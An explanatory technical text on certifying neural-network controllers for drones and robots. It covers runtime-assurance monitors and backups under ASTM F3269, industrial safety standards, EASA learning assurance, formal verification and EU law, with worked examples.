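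Developers must show that the monitor and backup work throughout the range of conditions in which the unverified controller is meant to operate. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, every operating point in that range needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable backup, and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe.

One example is a drone that inspects viaducts. Its learned controller is meant to fly beside and beneath the deck in winds of up to 10 metres per second. The monitor uses satellite navigation, which does not work under the deck. The backup controller brakes to a hover and lands, using a downward-facing sensor to measure the drone's speed. Engineers have proved that the backup works in winds of up to 8 metres per second.

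| Location | Wind | Monitor works | Backup works | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the deck | Up to 8 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beside the deck | 8–10 m/s | Yes | No | No |
| Beneath the deck | Up to 8 m/s | No | Yes | No |
| Beneath the deck | 8–10 m/s | No | No | No |

The developers have to close each gap or forbid flight in the conditions where it occurs. They could add a second monitor that measures the distance to the piers and deck with a laser rangefinder, and restrict flights to winds of up to 8 metres per second. They would also need evidence that the wind stays within this limit during flight, because a gust can exceed it even when the forecast made before take-off was below it.

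F3269-21 also distinguishes the bound that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the whole runtime-assurance system. The threshold has to leave enough room for delays and the recovery. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), which marks the changes between the editions, includes the 2017 text's breakdown of these delays.

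Suppose a drone's top speed is 12 metres per second and its backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared in the worst permitted wind. The drone then needs 18 metres to stop once braking begins. Before that, reading the sensors takes 0.1 seconds, the monitor's decision 0.05 and the backup's first response 0.15. The drone covers another 3.6 metres in those 0.3 seconds. With a buffer of 2 metres, the monitor must act at least 23.6 metres before the edge of the permitted area.

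### Changing the controller after approval

Developers can often change the unverified controller with little new certification work. ASTM says F3269-21 aims to allow upgrades that "minimize subsequent modifications to the certification or approval", but the standard does not exempt changes from approval, and the authority still decides what each one requires.

If new weights leave the drone's speed, permitted conditions and possible commands unchanged, the evidence for the monitor and backup should still hold. If the new controller flies at 15 metres per second, the same calculation gives a threshold of 34.6 metres, and the developers have to show that the sensors and the backup still work at that speed. A larger network could also slow the monitor down if they share a processor, so the developers might need to recheck the evidence for the monitor's timing.

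The same arrangement lets developers use commercial parts whose makers will not release the source code. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of mature software from the car industry. They also note that developers need not treat the unverified controller entirely as a black box. Assurance work already done on it can earn partial credit, but developers must then check whether an update invalidates that work.

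### Rated safety functions on ground robots

The industrial safety standards IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 13849, for the safety-related controls of machines, rate a specific safety function, such as "stop the cart before it reaches a person". The cart's navigation software needs no rating if it cannot interfere with that function.

ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. Engineers choose the required level based on how severe the possible injury is, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they can avoid it. If a cart could cause serious injury and people are often near it but can usually get out of its way, the required level is PL d.

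The performance level (PL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. Suppose the dangerous failure rates per hour are 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the scanner, 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the safety controller and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the brake circuit. Each is below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶, but they add up to 1.15 × 10⁻⁶, so the function achieves at most PL c. PL d also requires a suitable circuit structure, tests that detect faults, and disciplined software development, because a failure rate calculated from hardware faults does not account for a wrong formula in the monitor.

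Certified safety controllers have traditionally performed simple checks, such as whether someone has entered a zone. A monitor that computes reachable sets can be certified to the same standards, but its developers have to supply much more software evidence. They must also validate the stopping distance on the actual machine, because a wrong braking value can make the cart stop too late even if the computer works correctly.

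The main standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including its tools, workpieces and surroundings. The new edition makes the requirements for individual safety functions more explicit and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Typical safety functions limit the arm's speed, confine it to a set space or stop it when a person comes too close, regardless of which program is moving it.

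A manufacturer can therefore use a vision-language-action model to control an arm's task without claiming that the model is safe. The integrator still has to assess each application, because an arm that is safe on its own can be dangerous when it holds a knife. A driverless warehouse cart falls under a separate standard for industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, but can use the same kind of rated stop.

### Standards for humanoids

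Most of these safety functions end by stopping the machine, often by removing power from its motors, so they do not suit a humanoid that needs power to stay upright. ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that actively keep their balance, was still at an early drafting stage in 2025. Manufacturers could use parts of existing standards, but no finished standard defined a safe fall or an acceptable loss of balance. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

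The broader standard on functional safety and AI, ISO 22440, was also still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. Road vehicles are slightly further ahead, with ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and AI available since 2024.

### Learning assurance

Certifying the network itself requires evidence about how developers trained it. EASA calls this learning assurance. It is meant to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements and works on new inputs. EASA adds stages for data and training to the usual sequence of requirements, design, implementation and testing.

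EASA can apply these ideas to individual projects before general rules exist. After applicants proposed putting neural networks in aircraft systems, it issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). Applicants subject to this condition must meet every applicable objective in EASA's concept paper, which otherwise has no legal force.

The concept paper's second issue, from March 2024, requires separate data sets for training, for choosing between versions of the network and for the final test. Developers also have to look for operating conditions missing from the data. One method divides each condition into ranges and counts the examples in each combination of ranges. Five conditions, such as wind speed and brightness, with ten ranges each give 100,000 combinations.

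Another objective requires the final evaluation to cover all pairs of conditions. This example has only 1,000 combinations of two ranges, so testing is manageable, but it could still miss a failure that occurs only when dusk, rain and a strong gust coincide.

Developers must also give a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs than it did in development. One formula in the concept paper puts this gap below

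√((D ln(2n/D) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of training examples, D measures how complicated a function the network can represent, and δ is the permitted probability that the limit is wrong. Suppose D is 10,000, n is one million and δ is 1%. The limit on the gap is then 23 percentage points. A network with a 1% error rate in training might have an error rate of 24% in use, which is far too weak a claim for certification. To reduce the gap to one percentage point, the developers would need about 1.2 billion examples.

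EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large independent test set instead. With one million independent test examples, a standard statistical bound limits the gap between the measured and true error rates to about 0.15 percentage points at the same confidence. This bound holds only if future inputs resemble the test data, and it covers only the average error rate, so a rare but dangerous error could still fall within it.

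### Which networks can use this route

The restrictions on learning assurance exclude many robot controllers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only networks below assurance levels A and B that are trained by supervised learning before operation. It does not accept networks that keep learning in flight, and it does not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

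The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with a specific application rather than a general framework. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the recommendation. The function is level D. The FAA approved a document that sets out how Collins could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this as a precedent for certifying learned software under existing procedures, but it offers little guidance on certifying a network that flies an aircraft directly.

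EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for general rules on AI, on 10 November 2025. EASA intends it to implement the EU AI Act's requirements in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that it covers AI that assists people or works with them, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the general requirements to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers could update a network only through a controlled process, with training done outside operation.

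On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning, which produces many of the fastest robot controllers, and to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. The proposal gives developers a better idea of what evidence to prepare, but it does not yet make a reinforcement-learning controller certifiable.

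Industry is writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, with the participation of both authorities. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning before operation, up to level C. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and publication was planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would require is planned for June 2027.

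Publishing ED-324 would not resolve the FAA's concern that it focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The agency wants direct evidence of properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The concern is reasonable, because two teams can follow the same process and produce networks with quite different weaknesses.

### Where formal verification counts as evidence

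Formal verification is easiest to apply to the monitor and the backup. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis, although they still have to test the program on the computer it will run on. IEC 61508 recommends formal proof for more demanding safety functions, most strongly at the highest safety integrity level. Developers also have to justify their trust in the verification tool.

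EASA regards formal methods as a promising way to show that a learned component is robust, but it noted in 2024 that they seemed limited to "local evaluations". A local proof might show that a drone's command changes by at most 2% when sensor noise slightly alters one recorded input. The proof does not cover inputs far from that recording.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, so developers want proofs that cover more than tests do. These proofs must also cover the closed loop to count as evidence of safety.

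EASA gives formal methods a stronger role after training, when developers often convert a network to less precise arithmetic so that it runs faster on board. Developers have to show that the converted network keeps its required properties, and EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal ones. For the drone, a proof could show that the converted network's commands never differ from the original's by more than a set amount.

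*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, finds that formal methods can also help show that a network is stable and behaves as intended. It does not recommend particular tools. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that regulators do not recommend any either. Applicants therefore have to agree with the authority on which proofs will count, and they should do so before training the network, because a proof may be feasible only for certain network designs.

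### EU law on learned safety functions

EU law treats a safety function differently if it uses machine learning. From 20 January 2027, the new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as machinery with such safety systems built in.

Suppose a warehouse cart has a learned navigation controller and a conventional laser scanner that can stop it. The learned controller does not perform the safety function, so this rule does not require an outside assessment. If a neural network instead detects people and decides when the cart must stop, the rule may apply. The wording is unclear on whether the rule covers a network that no longer changes after training, so the manufacturer should settle the question with the assessment body early.

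The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it covers an AI safety component if product law requires an outside assessment of the product. These duties were due to apply to products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that the schedule has now been amended, so manufacturers should take both the date and their duties from the amended law rather than the 2024 text.

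The Act requires that a person be able to interrupt certain high-risk systems in a safe state. A stop button that cuts the power would meet the purpose of this rule for the cart but not for a drone in flight. The Act's requirements apply to aviation indirectly. EASA (2026) explains that Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, and the agency's own rules must then put the requirements into practice.

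### One drone through both routes

Suppose the safety assessment of the viaduct drone finds that leaving its permitted area would have a major effect, which means level C. The drone's controller is a small network trained before operation to imitate a model predictive controller, so the training counts as supervised learning. A remote pilot supervises the flight and can take over. The table lists the main evidence for each route.

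| Subject | Bounding the controller | Certifying the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Permitted area, wind limit, trigger distances | The same area and wind limit, plus the accuracy the network needs in each condition |
| Training data | None for the safety claim | Sources, checks for gaps, independent test data |
| Network | Range of commands, tests of normal performance | Training records, stability, robustness, limits on error for new inputs |
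| Monitor and backup | Development to level C, proof or tests of recovery | Only if the safety assessment calls for them |
| Operating conditions | A monitor and backup at every point | Tests across the whole range, including all pairs of conditions |
| Onboard computer | Isolation from the network, worst-case response time | Evidence that the converted network behaves like the trained one |
| After retraining | A check that the earlier limits still hold | New results for every objective the change affects |

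The network approach has one advantage in certification, because EASA recognises that an accurate model can supply all the test data for a network that imitates it. Developers can therefore easily generate millions of examples. They still have to show that the original controller is safe, because a perfect imitation would copy its mistakes.

The developers can present their evidence as an assurance case, which is a structured argument that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. For the bounded drone, the main claim might be that it leaves the permitted area less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Supporting claims would include:

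- The monitor detects every approach to the edge at least 23.6 metres away. The evidence is its proof and measurements of the sensors' errors.
- The backup stops the drone within 18 metres in winds of up to 8 metres per second. The evidence is a reachability proof and flight tests.
- The response takes at most 0.3 seconds. The evidence is a timing analysis on the onboard computer.
- No command can bypass the switch. The evidence is an inspection of the software and wiring, with deliberate faults in the network.

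Laying out the argument this way lets reviewers see what happens if a piece of evidence fails. If flight tests measure a response time of 0.5 seconds, the drone travels another 2.4 metres before it starts braking. This uses up the 2-metre buffer and takes the drone 0.4 metres past the edge, even though the proofs of the monitor and backup are unchanged.

Certifying the network requires showing that its commands keep the drone inside the area. A low average error does not establish this, because a few bad commands in a row near the edge may be enough to take the drone outside. In addition to the learning-assurance results, the developers would need either a closed-loop proof or strong evidence about complete flights. If a crash could have a hazardous effect, the function would need level B, and neither EASA's initial policy nor the first issue of ED-324 would cover the network.

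### Whether bounding excuses weak controllers

Nagarajan and colleagues consider it a benefit that bounding lets manufacturers install functions that authorities would otherwise never accept. A critic could see this as a danger, because a manufacturer that has certified the monitor has less reason to spend money on a better controller and may release one that operates safely only because the backup keeps taking over.

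The 2017 edition of F3269 advised manufacturers to design and test the controller so that it performs as intended, and treated repeated takeovers by the backup in one mission as a possible sign that the controller does not. The 2021 edition removed the list of principles that included this advice, but the reasoning still holds because no real backup works every time.

Suppose the drone's backup fails in one rescue out of 10,000, perhaps because of a gust stronger than the proof allows. A controller that needs rescuing once in 100 hours then causes one failure per million hours. If an update makes rescues necessary every hour, the rate rises to one failure per 10,000 hours, ten times the limit for level C, even though the monitor and backup have not changed and every proof about them is still correct. SOTER's simulated drone needed rescuing more than once an hour.

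An authority could therefore make a maximum rescue rate part of the approval. With this backup, one rescue per 20 hours would use half of the level C limit. The manufacturer would have to test each new controller against that rate before release and keep counting rescues in service.

Existing standards already require some confidence in the controller. For a control system developed outside IEC 61508, the standard doesn't allow a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and even that claim needs supporting data. The aviation guideline ARP4754A, to which F3269-21 refers for safety assessments, covers the case where two independent parts protect against a catastrophic failure. If one part meets level A, the other must generally meet at least level C. A learned controller used as the other part would need a level A monitor and its own learning assurance, at the highest level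 that the first issue of ED-324 is due to cover.
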